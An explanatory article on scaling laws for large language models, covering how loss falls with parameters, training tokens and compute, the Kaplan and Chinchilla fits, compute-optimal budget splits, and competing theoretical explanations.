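# Scaling laws for very large language models: how capability grows with parameters, data and compute

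## What is scaled, and how is the result measured?

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that estimates a model's prediction error from its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computation used in training. Researchers find the formula by training a series of small and medium-sized models, plotting their errors and fitting a curve to the points. If the curve still holds at larger scales, they can use it to estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it.

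### Tokens, parameters and the loss

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their web text contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model trains on.

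The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and N is the number of parameters. They start out random. In each training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model and compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. It then works out which direction of change in each parameter would have made those tokens more probable, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. Nobody supplies rules of grammar during this process. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly in batches of 3.2 million, over roughly 100,000 steps.

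The loss measures how badly a model predicts. Take the sentence "The kettle boiled over." and suppose that each word, and the full stop, is one token. The probabilities here are made up:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The kettle | boiled | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle boiled | over | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The kettle boiled over | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

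The average of the last column, 2.07, is the loss, or average cross-entropy per token, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. More than half of the total comes from "kettle", which is hard to guess from "The". Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, as the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) explains with a similar sentence in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257.

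The test text has to be new to the model, or a good score may only reflect memorization. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing. Brown and colleagues had to drop several standard tests because GPT-3's training text contained them. They instead used the Penn Treebank, a collection of older newspaper text. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on it, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model under the same conditions.

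Losses on different texts are not comparable. In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4, a perplexity of 2.5, measured on the company's own code. The figure is low both because GPT-4 is a better model than GPT-3 and because code is much easier to predict than newspaper prose.

### Training compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

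C ≈ 6 × N × D

To process one token, the model uses each parameter once. It multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, so the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, or 2N for N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. The parameters sit in large matrices, and for each matrix the backward pass computes two products, each requiring as many operations as the forward one. One product gives the effect of the parameters on the loss, and the other gives the effect of the matrix's inputs, which is needed to continue the calculation to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token.

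For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23, using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would take about ten years to perform that many.

The 6ND rule omits attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the size of this omission for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The ratio of attention compute to all other compute is about the context length divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values it carries per token). GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so attention adds roughly 2 percent. At a width of about 8,000 and a context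 of 64,000 tokens, attention would take as much compute as everything else, and 6ND would leave out half the total.

Because C depends on the product of parameters and training tokens, models of very different sizes can require about the same compute. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a smaller version of GPT-3 has 2.65 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model from Facebook, has only 355 million parameters but trained on 2 trillion tokens. Both took between 4 and 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train.

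All of these are dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so its N in the compute rule is the number of these active parameters.

### Power laws, and the floor under them

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute (C) reduces the loss (L) by a tenth, a loss of 4.00 falls to 3.60, then 3.24, then 2.92. On ordinary axes, these points form a curve that drops steeply and then looks almost flat, which can wrongly suggest that progress has stopped. On log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal factors, the same points lie on a straight line, because L = aC^(−b) becomes log L = log a − b log C. The exponent b sets the slope and is about 0.046 in this example.

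Both plots are accurate. The sixth tenfold increase in compute still reduces the loss by a tenth, but it requires 100,000 times as much extra compute as the first.

A pure power law would carry the loss towards zero, and that cannot happen with real text. Nobody can complete "My neighbour's dog answers to the name of" with certainty, however much they have read. So many fits add a constant, the irreducible loss E:

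L = E + aC^(−b)

The reducible loss is whatever remains after subtracting E. On log-log axes the total loss now bends and levels off at E, while the reducible loss alone still makes a straight line. The trouble is that the bend can be very hard to see. Compare two made-up laws, one with no floor and a tenth off the loss for each tenfold increase in compute, the other with a floor of 1.70 and a fifth off the reducible part:

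| Compute | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.17 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| 1 million | 2.13 | 2.30 |
| 100 million | 1.72 | 2.09 |
| 10 billion | 1.39 | 1.95 |

Over the first four tenfold steps, the two laws never differ by more than 0.07, so a researcher with somewhat noisy measurements could fit either. In the last row of the table, the law without a floor gives a loss below the other law's floor. A good fit over the measured range is therefore weak evidence about how much further the loss can fall.

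Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws and saw no bend at the upper end of the range they tested, though they added that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later the same year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted a separate floor for each kind of data, including images and video, and found that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, followed a power law. Under some assumptions about infinite data and compute, the floor estimates the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. For language, however, the paper plotted only the total loss.

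Including a floor proved useful in practice for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant, which is the floor, to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the large run began, OpenAI used this fit to predict its final loss with high accuracy. This confirms the curve over that range of compute but does not determine E, for the reason given in the table.

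E varies within a language, because the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding text gets longer. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, treat the rate at which uncertainty about the next token falls as a measurable property of a text. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it did not know the inherent entropy of its own test data, which sets the floor on the loss.

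### Loss is not ability

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and becomes a base model. Post-training is any later training. It uses either examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Raschka roughly divides the two stages by saying that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

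The classic scaling laws predict the loss of base models, but people care about whether a model can answer a question or repair a program. The rest of the subject depends on how well loss predicts that ability. OpenAI proposes perplexity as a measure for the whole industry but concedes that it "does not directly correspond to a task we care about". In the same post, OpenAI points out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capability without changing perplexity.

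Some of the gap between loss and capability arises because loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens contains one sum with a one-token answer. If a model raises the probability of that answer from 0.01 to 0.99, it has learned to do the sum, but its average loss on the document falls by less than 0.005 nats per token, which slightly better prediction of commas could also achieve.

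GPT-3's score on a task can change while its parameters and its loss on ordinary text stay the same. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues measured 76.2 percent when GPT-3 saw only the passage and 86.4 percent when it first saw a few solved examples. The solved examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 percent. On ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, the same GPT-3 scored between 34 and 40 percent, while guessing among the three possible answers would give 33 percent.

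Brown and colleagues found that scores on most of their tests rose fairly smoothly with model size. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that while average loss follows a smooth curve, some tasks improve steadily, others level off, and a few get worse as models grow. Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still tracks the performance that users perceive, but this is an impression, and he does not offer a measurement. A lower loss is good evidence that a model has improved at something, but much weaker evidence of which tasks it now does better.

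### The first large measurements

Theorists had long expected error to fall as a power of the amount of training data, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this on real tasks at Baidu Research, using about 50 years of graphics processor (GPU) time. They shuffled each dataset and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, typically starting from a thousandth of the whole. For each portion, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on a fixed set of test examples, then plotted these lowest errors against the amount of data.

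Power laws appeared in every domain they tried, with exponents far smaller than the theory had predicted. The last column below follows from the exponents, on the assumption that the line continues:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | −0.066 | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
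| German–English translation | share of tokens wrong | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | share of characters wrong | −0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification | share of images wrong | −0.309 | about 9 times |

These rows are not strictly comparable, because the exponent depends on the measure as well as the task. For the same image models, it was −0.309 when only the top guess counted and −0.488 when any of the top five guesses could be correct. The translation figure is also a projection. Even so, language stands out as the domain where more data helped least.

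Hestness and colleagues found that better methods shifted the power-law line for error without changing its slope. Two quite different network designs gave almost exactly the same exponent for word-level language models. For character-level models, a change of training algorithm lowered the whole curve by about 5 percent and left it nearly parallel to the original. They sketched the full curve in three regions. With very little data, a model can only guess (for images, this meant fewer than about 25 examples per class). With more data, error falls as a power law, and it finally levels off at an irreducible error, which they reached only on toy problems.

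Some of their largest language runs landed above the line, but more careful tuning brought them back to it or close to it. A bend in such a plot may therefore come from poor tuning as easily as from a real lower limit on error. They also used types of network that transformers have since replaced, and they varied the amount of data and found the best model size for each amount. For the word models, the best size grew roughly as the 0.69th power of the data, so ten times the text required about five times the parameters.

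## How does the loss fall as models grow, and why so regularly?

The word models of 2017 were recurrent networks, and nobody had yet measured transformers over a wide range of sizes. Kaplan and colleagues did so at OpenAI in January 2020. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated. Most runs used the same context length (1,024 tokens), batch size (about half a million tokens) and number of training steps (250,000). Each of these runs processed about 130 billion tokens, so a model trained on the full dataset went through it almost six times.

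To see the effect of one quantity, they had to make sure the other two were not limiting the model's performance. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained a single large model of about 700 million parameters on fixed portions of the text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer improved. For compute, they found the model with the lowest loss at each amount of compute.

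Kaplan and colleagues also left the embedding table out of N. This table, at the start of a transformer, holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and in a small model it contains most of the parameters. With two layers and a width of 128, the table has 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network about 0.4 million. Deep and shallow models seemed to follow different curves when the table was counted, but nearly all of them fell on one line when it was left out.

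### Three power laws

Each of the three quantities gave a power law, and the paper's formulas are simple enough to use with a pocket calculator. The last two columns follow from the exponents:

| What limits the model | Loss in nats per token | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | loss × 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
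| Training tokens | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | loss × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | loss × 0.89 | about a million times |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The large constants mark where each formula would reach a loss of exactly 1. They change with the vocabulary and have no deep meaning.

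If a model has a loss of 3.00 nats, the compute law predicts a loss of 2.67 for a successor trained with ten times the compute, used well. Another factor of ten gives 2.38, and a third gives 2.12. These steps are small but far larger than the noise, since two runs that differed only in their random starting parameters ended about 0.02 nats apart.

The compute law covers eight orders of magnitude, the parameter law six and the data law a little over two, so the data law rests on the narrowest evidence. Kaplan and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.057 but adjusted it to 0.050 because they had used one batch size throughout, which wastes compute in some runs. The other kinds of curve they tried, including logarithms, fitted visibly worse.

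The shape of the network made surprisingly little difference to the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. By the parameter law, lowering the loss by 3 percent takes about one and a half times as many parameters, so shape has some effect, but it is small compared with the effect of varying size by a factor of a million. Only networks with a single layer or extreme proportions fell far from the line. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

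The models were trained only on web pages, but their losses on books and Wikipedia fell along with their loss on web text, staying higher by a nearly constant amount. A developer could therefore measure progress on one kind of text and expect similar progress on others.

### From the curves to GPT-3

Kaplan and colleagues used their fits to work out how a developer should divide a larger compute budget, C, between model size and training data. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model a little over five times larger on nearly twice as many tokens.

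This looks odd beside the table, where data has the larger exponent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, remarks on the apparent contradiction. The answer is that the table describes models trained until they stop improving, and such training is a poor use of compute. For a model that stops after S steps on ample data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a sum of two terms:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

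Here N_c and S_c are constants. The first term is the loss that would remain however long training lasted, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. The second term shrinks quickly because its exponent is ten times larger. Cutting both terms by a tenth takes about four times the parameters but only 15 percent more steps. Most of the additional text goes into larger batches, because the largest batch a model can use efficiently grows as its loss falls.

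The best plan under this formula is to train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10 percent above its eventual level. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this takes 65 percent less compute than training a smaller model to within 2 percent of its eventual level and reaching the same loss. The larger model has 2.7 times the parameters and trains for about an eighth of the steps. Later work shifted the recommended balance between model size and training text heavily towards more text.

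GPT-3 followed the same direction. Its 175 billion parameters made it more than a hundred times larger than the biggest model in the 2020 fits, and it trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with about 5,600 for RoBERTa-Large. For GPT-3's compute, about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives an even larger best size of 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size.

GPT-3 was also the first serious test of the compute curve outside the range to which it had been fitted. Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3 together with its smaller versions, adding six tiny models with as few as 100,000 parameters. The power law continued over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure". A hundredfold extrapolation is a demanding test for a fitted curve, but it is too short to rule out a floor on the loss.

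### What a theory has to explain

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their formulas. They compared them to the gas laws, which engineers could use long before physicists derived those laws from the motion of molecules. A similar derivation for the scaling laws is still missing, or at least disputed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct explanations, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that the basic reason for the power law "remains unclear".

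It is unclear which exponent the theories should reproduce, because they generally describe the reducible loss, while the exponents in the table describe the total loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) quotes a parameter exponent of 0.35 for the models in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, from a fit that includes a floor. At that rate, ten times the parameters removes more than half of the reducible loss that comes from limited size. By the older formula, it removes 16 percent of the total loss. Both curves can pass close to the same points, but a theory would have to explain a very different exponent for each.

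### The dimension of the data

The oldest of these explanations is geometric. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but most arrangements of pixels are not faces. Those that are faces differ in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. The number of these ways is the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, and the set of realistic examples is the data manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that a network in effect divides this manifold into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each.

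Halving the width of every region in a d-dimensional space takes 2^d times as many regions, so with D training examples the distance between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network interpolates linearly between the points it has learned, its error between them is proportional to the square of that distance. Near its minimum, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as the fourth power of the distance, or D^(−4/d). The same reasoning applies to parameters, assuming each one lets the network fit roughly one region.

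Ten times the data would cut the loss by 99 percent with two dimensions, but by only about 17 percent with fifty. The theory therefore attributes the slow progress on language to its many dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the 0.35 from the fit with a floor implies about 11.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument and separated two situations. In the one just described, called resolution-limited scaling, either parameters or data are so plentiful that only the other matters, and the exponent depends on the data. The second, variance-limited scaling, occurs when a small model of fixed size trains on more and more examples. Its loss approaches the best that a model of its size can do, and the remaining gap comes from random variation in the training sample. That variance shrinks as 1/D, so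 ten times the data leaves a tenth of the gap. Widening a network on a small fixed dataset similarly shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/width. The variance-limited exponent is 1 whatever the data, but the loss levels off at a plateau set by the resource that stayed fixed.

Bahri and colleagues tested the first situation with pairs of networks. A random "teacher" network labelled artificial inputs whose dimension, d, they could set, and a "student" network learned from the labels. The students' exponents were close to 4/d. On standard image datasets, where the dimension has to be estimated, they found the relationship "less clear". The exponent of 1 for variance-limited scaling also appeared on real data, with networks of about a thousand parameters or datasets of about a hundred examples.

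A further experiment used small photographs sorted into 100 classes. Merging the classes into broader groups left the data exponent unchanged, but adding noise to a second set of photographs changed it considerably. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the classification task, as one would expect from the geometric picture.

Other researchers have begun to use the two regimes to diagnose what limits a model. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in MIST, a family of chemistry models, and concludes that data is now the bottleneck. An exponent of 0.54 would mean a dimension of at least 7, but this doesn't test the theory, because nobody measured the dimension separately. The diagnosis also requires the network to behave like a linear model. For deep networks, Bahri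 and colleagues derive an exponent of 1 in width, which is only about 0.5 in parameters.

Under the geometric theory, the loss can keep falling along the same curve as long as parameters and data grow together and finer detail remains to be learned. If either parameters or data stop growing, the theory predicts that the curve will bend. The theory does not account for the unpredictability of text, because in its derivation the right answer is a smooth function of the input and the loss can fall to zero.

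### Skills in order of frequency

Smooth interpolation describes image recognition more naturally than it describes knowing the capital of Peru or how to carry a digit in a sum. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful ones first. The power law comes from a third assumption, that the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). Word frequencies follow a similar rule, known as Zipf's law.

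A network that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on predictions that require later ones. The reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of those later quanta, which is proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is α. A network may need, say, a hundred examples to learn a rare quantum, and those examples are thinly spread through the data, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)) and the data exponent is α/(α+1).

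Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that meets these assumptions. It contained 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. On any one puzzle, a network went abruptly from failure to success at some size or amount of data, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism is possible, though only in data designed for it.

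Michaud and colleagues also measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, an open model family, on about 10 million tokens of real text. A few tokens suddenly became predictable at a certain model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. The theory can account for this if such tokens depend on many quanta at once, but that makes it hard to falsify. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

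They also tried to count the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that pulled its parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for example, each token continued a numbered sequence. The theory required the group sizes to fall off with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two values agree within that uncertainty, but the test is weak, because any loss exponent between about 0.04 and 0.44 would have passed.

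The data exponent is a stricter test of the theory, which does poorly on it. The theory predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the theory can predict the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

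In this theory, whether the curve continues depends on the full list of skills and their frequencies, which nobody has observed. If there are always rarer skills to learn and their frequencies follow a power law, the loss keeps approaching its floor along the same power law. If the list ends, or the frequencies drop faster, the loss falls below that power law as the last skills are learned. In either case, each new skill is rarer than the one before, so learning it takes more text.

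### Features that share dimensions

Liu, Liu and Gore study how a transformer represents features, such as tokens and concepts, internally. Each feature is a vector of m numbers, where m is the model's width. At most m such vectors can be perpendicular to one another, but a language model needs many more. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it must also represent concepts that span several tokens. The vectors must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it picks up a little false signal.

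Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. If many vectors spread out as evenly as possible in a model of width m, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, or 0.001 at a width of 1,000 and 0.0005 at a width of 2,000. The error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so this part of the loss halves whenever the width doubles, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs.

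To test the idea, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then recover them. A training setting controlled how many features the network kept. When it kept only the most common ones, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, which is essentially Michaud and colleagues' mechanism. When it kept all of them in superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for three different frequency patterns, though it fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

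They then examined four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between the vectors used to choose the next token shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss, minus a constant, fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, near the predicted 1. Because parameter count grows with width in these families, an exponent of 1 in width corresponds to about 0.40 in parameters, near the 0.35 of the Chinchilla models.

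This theory matches real language models more closely, quantitatively, than any other here, but the fit allows a different constant for each model family and test set, which makes agreement easier. A more serious problem is that wider models are usually deeper as well, so the measurements cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues simply expect the part of the loss that depends on depth to behave like the part that depends on width. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), Yizhou Liu's later summary of three papers, gives depth its own mechanism, in which successive layers reduce error by averaging. The superposition paper does not cover how loss scales with data.

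The theories may in part describe different curves, which matters for choosing between them. Hestness and colleagues measured how loss falls with more data, and found that the slope changed with the task but hardly at all with the network. The superposition theory's account of interference concerns how loss falls with model width. A cleaner comparison would train the same set of transformers on texts with very different statistics. A width exponent that changed with the text would favour the theories based on dimension or skill frequency, while one that stayed near 1 would favour superposition.

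Superposition does not imply steady returns. At infinite width the interference disappears, but the fitted loss stays above zero. Doubling the width in the usual proportions takes nearly six times as many parameters, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because it has become inefficient. They also note that between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, developers seem to have added mainly depth, so a curve measured on smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

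### Signs of a bend

Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction in their own formulas. If training follows their advice, the amount of text grows only as about the 0.26th power of compute, C. The data law then allows the loss to fall no faster than about C^−0.03, while the compute law has it falling as C^−0.050. The two curves must eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the available text allows. The researchers put the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. They also guessed that 1.7 might be roughly the entropy of the text.

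GPT-3 used a bit more than a third of that compute and showed no clear bend, which is compatible with the estimate given its uncertainty. The location of the crossing also depends on how fast the training text grows with compute. If text grows as the square root of compute, as later work recommends, the data law allows the loss to fall as about C^−0.048, so the two lines are almost parallel and the crossing moves far away.

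Some models do depart from the line, and the causes are hard to determine. The largest of the seven Pythia models did not fit the trend of the other six, and Michaud and colleagues left it out when they measured the exponent. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's models followed a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but that Gopher, with 280 billion, was noticeably off it. The paper suggests that either Gopher had trained too little or the power law fails at that scale. There were no models of intermediate size to show where the departure began.

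The later revision of Kaplan and colleagues' advice makes the first explanation more likely, since by the new standard Gopher was trained on far too little text for its size. But short training may not fully explain the bend. Gopher stayed on the line on PG-19, a collection of old books, but was far off it on a set of news summaries, and short training alone would presumably have hurt both results. Each kind of text also has its own floor, and the bend should appear first where the floor is highest.

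## How should a training budget be split between parameters and tokens?

Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, barely more than one token per parameter, which was typical of its time. GPT-3 and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 were also trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on only 270 billion. Developers were spending nearly all their extra compute on larger models, roughly as Kaplan and colleagues had advised.

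In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether this was the best use of the compute. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the combination of parameters, N, and tokens, D, that gives the lowest loss for any fixed amount of compute, C. They estimated it by three methods, which partly share the same training runs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments.

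### The envelope of the training curves

One method was to train models of many sizes, up to about 10 billion parameters, and see which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. Over each run, they cut the learning rate, which sets how far a training step moves the parameters, tenfold. The loss drops as the learning rate shrinks, so a model halfway through a long run looks worse than one that has finished a shorter run on the same number of tokens. Using several run lengths makes the comparison fairer.

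Each run gives a curve of loss against compute. A small model's curve falls early and then flattens, while a larger model's curve starts higher and crosses below it later. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, Hoffmann and colleagues found the model with the lowest loss and recorded its size and the number of tokens it had processed by that point. They fitted power laws to these points and found that the best N and the best D both grew as C^0.50. Extended to Gopher's compute, which DeepMind put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the power laws gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

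The points with the lowest loss for their compute all fell in the last 15 percent of their training runs. A developer therefore has to decide how long to train before starting, so that the learning rate shrinks on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Setting the schedule for a run more than 25 percent longer than the actual one clearly raised the loss.

### Models with equal compute

A more direct method is to fix the compute and vary the size of the model. With 10^21 FLOP, a model of 1 billion parameters can train on 167 billion tokens, while one of 10 billion parameters can train on only 17 billion. The loss is lowest at a size between these two, because the small model has too little capacity to make full use of its text and the large one stops training long before it has learned what it could.

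Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, final loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped "isoFLOP" curve. They fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted power laws to the nine results. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51. For Gopher's compute budget, they projected an optimum of 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

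They repeated the procedure on two other collections of text, with four budgets for each. The exponents were 0.50 for both parameters and tokens on web pages from the C4 dataset, and 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens on computer code from GitHub. The near-equal split therefore holds for more than one mixture of text.

A parabola is symmetrical, but the real loss curve may not be. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the systematic biases that arise when the curve is lopsided or when the tested model sizes are not centred on its lowest point. These errors can grow when a developer extends the fitted line to much larger budgets.

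### A formula for the loss

Instead of looking for the best model at each budget, Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Adding the terms assumes that the loss added by having too few parameters does not depend on the amount of text, and vice versa.

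To find the five constants, they minimized the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They used the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives less weight to large misses than squaring them would, so that a few odd runs could not dominate the fit. A search of this kind can get stuck in a poor solution, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the approach as still widely used. The published constants were:

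| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| E | 1.69 |
| A | 406.4 |
| α | 0.34 |
| B | 410.7 |
| β | 0.28 |

With these exponents, increasing the parameters or the text tenfold cuts the corresponding term by about half. Existing theory, derived for much simpler networks and for training in general, had suggested that both exponents would be about 0.5, in which case the same increase would cut the term by 68 percent.

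### Deriving the best split

The formula has a best split for every budget, and finding it takes only a little calculus. The budget fixes the product of N and D, since C = 6ND. If a developer makes the model 1 percent larger, the tokens must therefore fall by about 1 percent. The larger model lowers the parameter term by α percent of its value, and the lost text raises the data term by β percent of its value. As long as the saving exceeds the cost, the developer should keep enlarging the model. At the best split they are equal:

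α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The same condition comes from replacing D with C/(6N) in the formula for the loss and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero. Making that replacement here and solving for N gives the best size, and dividing C/6 by N then gives the best number of tokens:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents of C become one half. With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model then has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens, so the ratio D/N stays at 1/G² for every budget. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) assumes equal exponents on the grounds that the measurements support it.

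Because β is smaller than α, the token term shrinks more slowly than the parameter term, so the number of tokens has to grow faster to keep the two sides in balance. Hoffmann and colleagues accordingly obtained C^0.46 for parameters and C^0.54 for tokens, close to the results of the other methods but favouring more text.

Small changes in the exponents matter when the compute budget is around 10^23 FLOP. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found less rounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the original Chinchilla paper's source file. With these, the equations give 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, as the original paper reports. The printed values of 0.34 and 0.28 give only 32 billion.

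The estimate of 40 billion parameters is well below the 63 and 67 billion from the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the Huber loss, which treated many low-compute runs as outliers, and to a slight bend in the data at high compute. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced much of the gap to a search that stopped too early, and their corrected constants agree with the other two methods.

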